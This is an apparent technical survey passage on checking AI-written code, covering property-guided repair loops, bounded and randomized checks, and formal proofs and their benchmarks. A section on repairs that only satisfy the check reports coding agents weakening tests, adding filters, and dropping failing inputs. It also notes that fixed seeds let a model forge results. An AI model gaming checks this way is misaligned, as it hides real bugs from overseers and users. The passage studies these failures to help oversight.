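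### Returning a counterexample to the coding model

The overseer can also pass a failure back to the model that wrote the code. PGS, the system by He and colleagues, does this without a person in the loop:

1. The coding model writes a program for the problem.
2. A second agent, the tester, writes five candidate properties as assertions. PGS discards any property that contradicts the sample answers supplied with the problem.
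3. The tester also writes 64 inputs that might expose a fault.
4. PGS inserts the assertions into the program and runs it on these inputs and the samples.
5. If several inputs violate a property, PGS picks the shortest and returns it to the coding model with the wrong output and the violated property.
6. The coding model repairs the program, and the process repeats from step 2, with at most five repairs.

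Step 2 is the only protection against wrong properties. PGS treats any remaining failure as a fault in the program, and the coding model has no way to dispute it. A property that is wrong only on unusual inputs could agree with every sample answer and then lead the model to break correct code.

Even a justified failure can look like a false alarm. In the earlier example about making a binary string's characters all equal, the assertion that two intermediate costs must be finite failed on 0011. Working through the program by hand shows that its final answer for this string, 2, was right. But the infinite cost came from a real mistake, and the program gives a wrong answer for 010. A reviewer who checked only the final answer for 0011 would have dismissed the failure.

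The model repaired this program by replacing it with a much simpler one. For each place where neighbouring characters differ, the new program adds the cost of flipping either everything before that place or everything after it, whichever is lower.

### A wrong answer or a broken property

He and colleagues also tested whether the way a failure is described affects the repair. They gave the model one chance to repair programs that had failed a sample test. In one condition, the feedback listed the input, the expected output and the actual output. In the other, it described the same failure as a violation of a property.

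For the faulty quicksort, the mismatch would be that [0, 0] should give [0, 0] but gave [0]. The broken property would be that each number must occur as often in the output as in the input, which fails for [0, 0]. Describing the broken property is more useful because it explains what goes wrong for every list that contains repeats.

On the hard problems of LiveCodeBench, 28.1% of the programs were correct before any repair. This rose to 32.0% when the model was given the mismatch and 36.2% when it was given the broken property, roughly double the gain. These failures were all real bugs because they came from sample tests with known answers. A clear but wrong property might mislead a model more than a vague error message would.

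Shorter counterexamples also led to more successful repairs. The researchers collected several counterexamples for each fault and compared repairs based on the shortest and longest ones. Averaged over three models, the shortest raised the share of correct programs by 13.2 percentage points on easy problems and 4.0 on hard ones, compared with 9.1 and 2.2 for the longest. This is a reason to shrink a counterexample even when no person will read it.

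*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) found that the content of feedback mattered more than its format in TextWorld, a set of text-based games. A model repaired its commands much more often when the feedback listed the commands allowed at that point, whether as prose or a structured record. Feedback that gave only the error's location did not help enough. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026), the feedback also includes all the model's earlier attempts and how they failed, so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake.

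### How often the repairs worked

The table shows the share of problems solved by two of the six models in He and colleagues' main experiment. "Other" is the best competing repair method they tested. For SWE-bench, the only comparison was SWE-agent, which already lets the model run tests and edit files.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-R1-32B: no repair | Other | PGS | Claude Sonnet 4: no repair | Other | PGS |
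|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 93.3% | 96.3% | 97.6% | 97.2% | 98.5% | 99.1% |
| MBPP (short Python exercises) | 73.8% | 84.4% | 87.2% | 93.5% | 95.5% | 96.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 64.4% | 73.6% | 76.5% | 63.1% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| CodeContests (programming contests) | 38.1% | 45.8% | 49.7% | 42.1% | 49.9% | 55.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | – | 34.4% | 37.3% | – | 65.5% | 70.2% |

PGS did best in every row, but it usually led the best competing method by only a few points. Competing methods therefore achieved most of the improvement over the unrepaired programs without using properties. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may benefit less on the easier benchmarks, where there is little left to repair.

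Most programs that were wrong at first on the harder problems stayed wrong. PGS repaired about 34% of the initial failures on LiveCodeBench with either model, and 19% to 24% on CodeContests. Better checks would have helped with only some of the rest. When the researchers gave DeepSeek-R1-32B feedback from all the hidden tests on LiveCodeBench, it still repaired only about 41% of its failures. A model may be unable to write a correct program even when a perfect check shows that its first attempt is wrong.

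The researchers also added the parts of PGS one at a time on LiveCodeBench:

| Version | Correct programs | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 64.4% | – |
| Shortest counterexample | 67.2% | +2.8 |
| Model-written properties | 68.5% | +1.3 |
| Discarding properties that contradict the samples | 71.6% | +3.1 |
| Up to five repairs | 76.5% | +4.9 |

Discarding wrong properties raised the score more than writing the properties had. This fits the high rate of false alarms in the other studies and supports checking properties against known answers first. The 2.8-point gain from writing properties is harder to interpret. The paper labels the baseline as feedback from mismatches, but the baseline score equals the model's score without any repair, so part of that gain may come from having any feedback at all.

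PGS used about 1.6 times as many tokens per round as Self-Edit, a simpler repair method, but it had solved more problems after two rounds than Self-Edit had after five.

### Repairs that satisfy only the check

A repair loop normally stops when the checks pass. *ExecCritic* (2026), for example, repairs code against a fixed, model-written test and submits the patch as soon as the test passes. If a check is weak, the loop may stop at a program that passes it without doing what the user wanted.

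The agent that found NumPy's `wald` bug suggested, as its main fix, replacing any negative number with 0. That would have passed the agent's own test, which checked only that no number was negative, but the function would still have drawn from the wrong distribution. The negative numbers came from a calculation that lost precision by subtracting nearly equal quantities. Maaz and colleagues replaced that calculation instead, and NumPy's maintainers found that the relative error fell by nearly ten orders of magnitude.

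A repair can also be too narrow. If a model is told only that quicksort fails on [0, 0], it could add a special case for that list. New inputs would quickly expose this, because [1, 1] would still fail. The overseer should therefore generate fresh inputs after each repair and keep the old counterexample as an example test. Fresh inputs would not expose the zeros in `wald`, however, because zeros always satisfy the property. Catching them requires a stronger property, such as one about the average of many samples.

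The other danger is that the model loosens the check. Agentic-PBT's prompt tells the model to narrow the range of inputs or add a filter when it decides that a failure is a false alarm. This is the right response if the failing input was invalid, but it hides the bug if the input was valid. Hypothesis reports that models also add unnecessary limits, such as a maximum list length, and that telling them not to hasn't fully solved the problem.

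Even an agent that reports a bug may leave the failing input out of its final test. Naziri and colleagues describe a session on `torch.fft.ifftshift`, a PyTorch function that rearranges data along chosen dimensions. The agent reported a failure when there were no dimensions to rearrange, but its final test no longer generated that case, so someone who ran only that test would have seen it pass. Naziri and colleagues recommend that agents record the inputs they exclude, which would give the overseer a short list to review.

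If the coding model can't edit the checks, it can't get past a failure by changing them, but a wrong check can then block a correct repair. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) uses the term "misguided tests" for tests that pass on faulty code and fail on the fixed version. A model can write such tests when it infers the expected behaviour from faulty code, and when they later fail, the repair seems to have broken something.

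If a test seems incomplete, too specific or wrong, *ExecCritic* lets the agent submit a patch that still fails it. This option is useful to an overseer, provided the failure stays visible and the agent has to explain it. In the `item_hash` example, the best result would be the correct patch, with the test still failing on [1,2] and [2,1] and a note that list order may not be meant to matter. A model that had to make the test pass could remove the sorting, which would break any program that relies on reordered lists having the same hash.

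## Between running the code and proving it correct

A repaired program that passes its checks may still fail on an input that nobody tried. Lahiri separates specification, which describes what the code should do, from verification, which checks that the code does it. How much a pass shows depends on both. An overseer can keep the same specification and choose how thoroughly to enforce it.

Sorting is a good example, because the two conditions from the earlier quicksort test describe the right answer completely:

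```python
def is_sorted_version(xs, result):
    in_order = all(a <= b for a, b in zip(result, result[1:]))
    same_items = Counter(result) == Counter(xs)
    return in_order and same_items
```

The table compares six ways to use this postcondition.

| Method | What a pass guarantees | Inputs covered | Work needed | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain run | the program finished on this input | one | running the program | the output may be wrong |
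| Example test | the output for this input is right | one per test | working out each answer | any other input may fail |
| Runtime contract | no caller receives a result that breaks the postcondition | every call while the check is on | writing the postcondition and running it on every call | the program may stop while people are using it |
| Property-based test | with 95% confidence, fewer than about 3/n of the generator's inputs fail, after n passes | a random sample | writing the postcondition and a generator | inputs that the generator rarely or never produces may fail |
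| Exhaustive check within a bound | the postcondition holds for every input within the bound | all inputs up to some size | computing time that grows steeply with the bound | larger inputs may fail |
| Formal proof | the postcondition holds for every valid input, if the proof's assumptions are true | all inputs that meet the precondition | a formal specification and a proof | the specification, tools or assumptions may be wrong |

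The earlier quicksort, which loses numbers equal to its pivot, passes the first two because it returns a result for [3, 1, 2] and that result is [1, 2, 3]. No other list meets the postcondition for this input, so the example test checks the whole postcondition, but only for that input.

A runtime contract can stop code from returning a wrong result, but it doesn't show that the code is right. If `quicksort` checked `is_sorted_version` before returning, a school that used it to sort pupils' ages would get an error instead of a list with ages missing. Testing in advance can't guarantee this for every list the school will sort.

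Changing `x > pivot` to `x >= pivot` stops the code from losing numbers, and the corrected version passes a property-based test. But it still crashes on a list of 1,000 different numbers that are already in order. The first number is always the smallest, so each call removes one number and passes the rest to another call. By default, Python stops a program at about 1,000 nested calls. Hypothesis rarely generates lists anywhere near that long, so the test would almost certainly miss the crash.

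### Every input up to a bound

A tester can run the code on every input up to a certain size instead of sampling. There are only seven lists of at most two elements where each element is 0 or 1, and one of them, [0, 0], exposes the bug in the original quicksort.

For quicksort, a limit on the length is the only limit the tester needs. The function only compares numbers, so it treats [50, −3, 50] exactly as it treats [1, 0, 1]. Any list of up to eight integers has a counterpart made of numbers from 0 to 7, which the tester gets by replacing each number with its rank. The number of lists to run is:

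1 + 8 + 8² + … + 8⁸ = 19,173,961

An ordinary computer can run this check in minutes. If every list passes, the postcondition is certain to hold for all lists of up to eight integers, however large the integers are. Raising the limit to ten integers means checking 11,111,111,111 lists, about 580 times as many.

Other code depends on the actual values of its inputs, and these can have too many combinations to run. Five 32-bit integers have 2¹⁶⁰. A bounded model checker instead unrolls each loop a fixed number of times, turns the result into a logical formula, and has a solver search for values that break the postcondition. If the solver proves that there are none, the postcondition holds for all values within the bound.

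Small inputs expose many faults, as Keles, Shi and colleagues found with search trees. But many library sorting functions use one method for short lists and another for long ones. A check limited to lists of up to eight numbers would never reach the second method or the crash at about 1,000 numbers.

### A proof for every input

In Dafny, the same postcondition takes two lines:

```dafny
method Sort(xs: seq<int>) returns (result: seq<int>)
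  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |result| ==> result[i] <= result[j]
  ensures multiset(result) == multiset(xs)
```

The `ensures` lines require the result to be in order and to contain the same numbers as the input, equally often. What changes is that the verifier accepts the method only if it can prove these statements for every list. For the corrected quicksort, the proof goes like this:

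1. For an empty list, the function returns an empty list, which meets the postcondition.
2. For a longer list, assume that the function works on all shorter lists. Both groups are shorter because neither contains the pivot, so the function sorts both correctly.
3. Every number in the first group is smaller than the pivot, and every number in the second is at least as large. The joined list is therefore in order.
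4. Every number other than the pivot belongs to exactly one group, so none disappears or appears twice.

Step 4 is false for the original version, because a second number equal to the pivot belongs to neither group. Someone trying to prove that version correct would find the fault without running the program.

*AlgoVeri* (2026) divides a verified program into its implementation, specification and proof, and distinguishes two kinds of tools for checking it. Dafny and Verus (a verifier for Rust) pass most of the reasoning to an automatic solver, and the programmer adds hints such as loop invariants. In Lean, the programmer builds the proof from explicit steps. When Dafny rejects a program, the code may be wrong or the solver may need another hint, so a failed proof is harder to interpret than a counterexample.

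Even a complete proof wouldn't rule out the crash on 1,000 ordered numbers. It would show that the nested calls eventually end, but it would treat the computer's memory as unlimited.

### Random checks that work for any input

The 3/n bound depends on how the generator chooses inputs. A few computations have a random check whose guarantee holds for every input, because the randomness is in the check rather than in the choice of inputs.

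The standard example is Freivalds' test for matrix multiplication. Suppose a program receives two n × n matrices A and B and claims that their product is C. The tester draws a vector r whose entries are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is right, the two are always equal. For example:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 51]

The semicolons separate rows. The last entry of C should be 50. The four possible vectors give:

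| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | fails |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | fails |

The wrong product survives half the time, and no wrong product can do better. To see why, let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has at least one nonzero entry, say d in row i and column j. Entry i of the vector Dr is then

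d × rⱼ + s

where s depends only on the other entries of r. Whatever s is, the sum can be zero for at most one of the two values of rⱼ. So a wrong product passes one trial with probability at most 1/2, and 20 independent trials with probability at most 1/2²⁰, which is less than one in a million.

Each trial multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, which takes about 3n² steps, while multiplying two n × n matrices by the usual method takes about n³. For n = 1,000, 20 trials take 60 million steps instead of a billion. For n = 10,000, they take 6 billion instead of a trillion.

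The guarantee holds even if an adversary chose all three matrices, as long as the tester draws the vectors afterwards. If a model knew the 20 vectors in advance, perhaps because the test used a fixed random seed, it could construct a large wrong matrix that passes the check for all of them. The arithmetic must also be exact, because rounding can make a correct product look wrong.

A similar trick can check half of the sorting postcondition. To test whether lists x and y contain the same integers equally often, the tester draws a random integer z and compares two products:

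(z − x₁)(z − x₂)…(z − xₙ) and (z − y₁)(z − y₂)…(z − yₘ)

If the lists contain the same items the same number of times, the products are always equal. Otherwise, the products are different polynomials and agree for at most as many values of z as the longer list has items. When the original quicksort turns [0, 0] into [0], the products are z² and z, which agree only when z is 0 or 1. If the tester draws z from a million integers, the chance of missing this error is at most two in a million.

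### Program checkers

Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, gave a general definition of such checks. A program checker for a problem takes a program P that always finishes, an input x, and a number k that sets how reliable the verdict must be. It can run P on other inputs too. It must meet two conditions:

- If P is correct on every input, the checker accepts with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.
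- If P's answer for x is wrong, the checker rejects with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.

If P gives the correct output for x but a wrong output for some other input, the checker may return either verdict. The checker must also be substantially faster than the best known way of solving the problem, so that it can't just solve the problem again.

Freivalds' test with k trials meets this definition. It checks one answer at a time, so the program could still be wrong on the next pair of matrices, but a user could run the checker on that answer too. The checker is in effect a runtime contract with a mathematical limit on how often it misses an error.

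Most software has no such checker. The definition requires an exact mathematical description of the right answer, and most requests made in ordinary language don't have one. Even when a description exists, there may be no known way to check an answer faster than finding it, as in the earlier problem about flipping characters in a binary string. Matrix multiplication and sorting are unusual in having both an exact description and a fast check.

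### Proof and testing together in Cedar

An organisation can also prove a small part of a system correct and test the rest against it. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how Amazon did this for Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what in an application. When a user tries to open a document, for example, the application sends the request to Cedar's engine, which allows or denies it according to the rules.

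The team wrote a simple model of the engine in Lean and a fast version in Rust for actual use. They proved properties of the model, such as that it denies a request whenever any "forbid" rule applies. Then they generated millions of random rules, requests and sets of data, ran both versions on them, and compared the results. Some parts, such as the code that reads rules from text, have no Lean model, so the team tested properties of their Rust code directly.

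| How the team found the bugs | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Proving properties of the Lean model | 4 |
| Comparing the Rust code with the model on random inputs | 10 |
| Round-trip tests of the code that reads and formats rules | 8 |
| Testing that rules accepted by Cedar's validator never cause type errors | 3 |

Testing found 21 bugs and the proofs found 4, but testing had much more code to search. The Rust code has 15,693 lines and the model has 1,673, so the counts don't show that testing is five times as good. The proofs also found a different kind of bug. All four were in the validator, which checks rules before use. One could have made the validator run forever, and Disselkoen and colleagues think testing would have had difficulty finding it.

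Good generators mattered here as well. A randomly generated rule usually refers to users or documents that don't exist, so it mostly tests how the engine handles errors. The team therefore generated a description of the data first, then data that fit it, and finally rules and requests that used the data.

The proofs cover every input to the model, but random tests check only a sample of inputs for agreement between the model and the Rust code. If the two disagreed on one request in a billion, a few million random requests would probably not show it.

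Disselkoen and colleagues considered proving the Rust code correct directly, but the tools of the time couldn't handle much of Rust's standard library and supported only some styles of code. Even for the small model, the proofs took 5,714 lines, 3.4 times as many as the model itself.

### Bugs in verified systems

Code that has been proved correct can still fail in use. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reported 16 bugs in three verified systems that run across several computers. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools and the proofs' assumptions about code they did not cover, such as the code that handles the network and files.

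The sorting example can fail in each of these places. If the specification left out `same_items`, a function that always returned an empty list would have a valid proof. A bug in the verifier could let it accept an invalid proof. The crash on 1,000 ordered numbers comes from the false assumption that there is always room for another nested call. Running the finished program on a long list exposes that assumption immediately, which is a good reason to keep some ordinary tests of proved code.

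### How often models can prove code correct

Writing proofs used to take so much work that few projects attempted it, and it was still difficult for models in 2025. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025) gave nine models formal specifications and had them write both code and proofs, usually with five attempts and error messages in between. Together, the models solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks, counting a task as solved if any model succeeded.

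*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,006 programming-contest problems in Rust. The best model, GPT-5.5, wrote correct code for 97.5% of them and correct specifications for 57.2%. Given the correct code and specification, it produced a valid proof on the first attempt for only 13.8%. It produced the code, specification and proof together for 6.8%.

A few months later, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported complete success on the proof task. The paper's verifier translates the Rust code and its specification into Lean, where an agent writes the proof. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 resulting theorems.

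| Experiment | Model | What the model received | Attempts allowed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues | GPT-5 | Lean specification | usually 5 | 17.9% |
| Bursuc and colleagues | GPT-5 | Verus specification | usually 5 | 30.9% |
| Bursuc and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.1 | Dafny specification | usually 5 | 67.5% |
| Xie and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | code and Verus specification | 1 | 13.8% |
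| Xie and colleagues, 200 problems | GPT-5.5 | code and Verus specification | 10 rounds of repair | 48.5% |
| Serbanuta and colleagues, 50 problems with the longest proofs | Claude Opus 5.5 | code and Verus specification | 10 | 98% |
| Serbanuta and colleagues, all problems | Claude Opus 5.5 | code and specification in Lean | 40 | 100% |

Part of the improvement comes from giving models the error messages and letting them try again. Of the 50 problems with the longest proofs, Opus 5.5 solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten. Retrying without the error messages helps much less. GPT-5.5 reached 20.5% with ten independent attempts, compared with 48.5% when it could repair its previous proof.

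The proofs were also cheap. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and none cost more than $5.67. The median cost is close to what Opus 4.8's property-based tests cost per problem in PBT-Bench, although those problems involved whole libraries. GPT-6.1 Sol proved all ten theorems in a sample for about $0.40 each.

One reason for caution is that Serbanuta and colleagues work for Asymptotic, which makes the tool. Their agents also had worked examples and could consult other finished proofs. The Verus proofs had been public since May 2026, so Opus 5.5 may have seen them before its Verus run, though no Lean proofs of these theorems existed. The programs are also short, with a median of 33 lines. Lahiri mentions VeriStruct, a system that verified nearly all the functions in 11 data-structure modules, so the approach isn't limited to single functions, but these modules are still far from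 a large application.

The most important limitation is that experts had already written the specifications. Serbanuta and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how well their results will carry over to customers' code, where somebody has to write the specifications from scratch.

### Proofs of weak or wrong specifications

Even the specifications in benchmarks are often wrong. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) used three AI agents to examine CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 programming exercises with specifications in Lean. The paper found faults in 80 of the specifications, and the CLEVER team accepted every finding.

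Fifteen of the faults involved confusing "if" with "and". The specification required that the input is valid and the result is right, when it should have required that the result is right if the input is valid. No program can satisfy the faulty version when the input is invalid.

When a flawed specification makes a proof fail, someone may notice the flaw. A specification that is too weak is more dangerous because the proof can succeed. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6 proved programs correct against the flawed specifications of 34 benchmark exercises. On the exercises with sound specifications, the best agent proved 92.3% of its programs correct.

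Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions in their own benchmark and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. Xie and colleagues had experts review every specification in VeriContest, but then found 60 incomplete postconditions by running them on wrong answers. One was for a function that returns the first and last positions of a number in a list, or −1 twice if the number is absent. The postcondition accepted [−9, −8], which are not valid positions.

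A program can also be verified without a specification of what it should do. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier system in which a model writes a program in Dafny before translating it into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote for HumanEval, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Without one, Dafny checks matters such as whether the program finishes and whether it reads past the end of a list, so it would accept a sorting method that returned its input unchanged.

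The paper's headline figure is that only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a separately written specification. This slightly overstates the problem, since a postcondition written directly in the method can be just as good. The postconditions were probably missing because the example in the system's prompt had none. An overseer who saw only the 99.1% figure could not know any of this.

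Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that always requires a separate specification. Of the programs it fully verified, 11.5% on one benchmark and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are one possible cause, but mistakes in the translation to Rust or in the tests could have contributed. On VeriContest, the researchers also checked the specifications of the 1,316 programs that had passed both the proof and the tests, and only 535 (40.7%) passed this check.

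### Does cheap proof make testing a stopgap?

Bursuc and colleagues imagine proof as a built-in last step of compiling a program, with people writing only specifications. If that happens, property-based testing looks like a temporary substitute for proof. At a dollar or two per proof, there is little reason to test only 100 random lists when a verifier can cover every list. A proof also needs no generator, so it avoids the misused filters and badly chosen ranges that hid many bugs in PBT-Bench.

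Lahiri argues that specifications are the bottleneck, because a verifier has nothing useful to check until somebody has stated what the code should do. In the meantime, Lahiri considers partial specifications such as tests and properties worth having. Gabriela Moreira, chief executive of the software-tools company Quint, says in TechRadar's *'Whatever you try to fix breaks things even more'* that verifying all of a program's code is still infeasible, and recommends combining methods.

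The tools still exclude a lot of ordinary code. Xie and colleagues left out problems that needed floating-point numbers or priority queues because Verus didn't support them. Serbanuta and colleagues had to rewrite parts of 27 problems, for example because their tool had no type for single characters. Some of these gaps will probably close, but other limits are mathematical. One exercise in CLEVER involves the Collatz sequence, which halves a number if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds 1. Nobody has proved that the sequence always reaches 1, so nobody can prove that a program that computes the sequence until it reaches 1 always finishes, though a tester can still run it on the first million numbers.

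It is less clear whether models are bad at writing specifications. GPT-5.5's score of 57.2% on VeriContest suggests that they are. On CLEVER, the best agent produced an arguably valid specification for 98.8% of the exercises over several runs, but it could prove only 41.6% equivalent to the official ones, largely because so many of the official ones were faulty. However, the exercises are simple, and the agents themselves judged which specifications were valid, with some inspection by the researchers. In 13 exercises, the agents' specifications and the official one followed different but equally defensible readings of the description, so a better model would not settle which is right.

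The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because an overseer can have a model prove a partial property instead of testing it. A proof shows that the property holds for every valid input, but it doesn't make a weak property stronger. When proofs are easy to produce, there is less need to test the code on more inputs, but the specification still needs testing on known right and wrong answers, as Xie and colleagues' 60 incomplete postconditions show.

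One of these models could probably prove, for about a dollar, that the earlier function `common` satisfies the property in `test_common` for every pair of lists, but the function would still keep the repeated numbers that the user didn't want.
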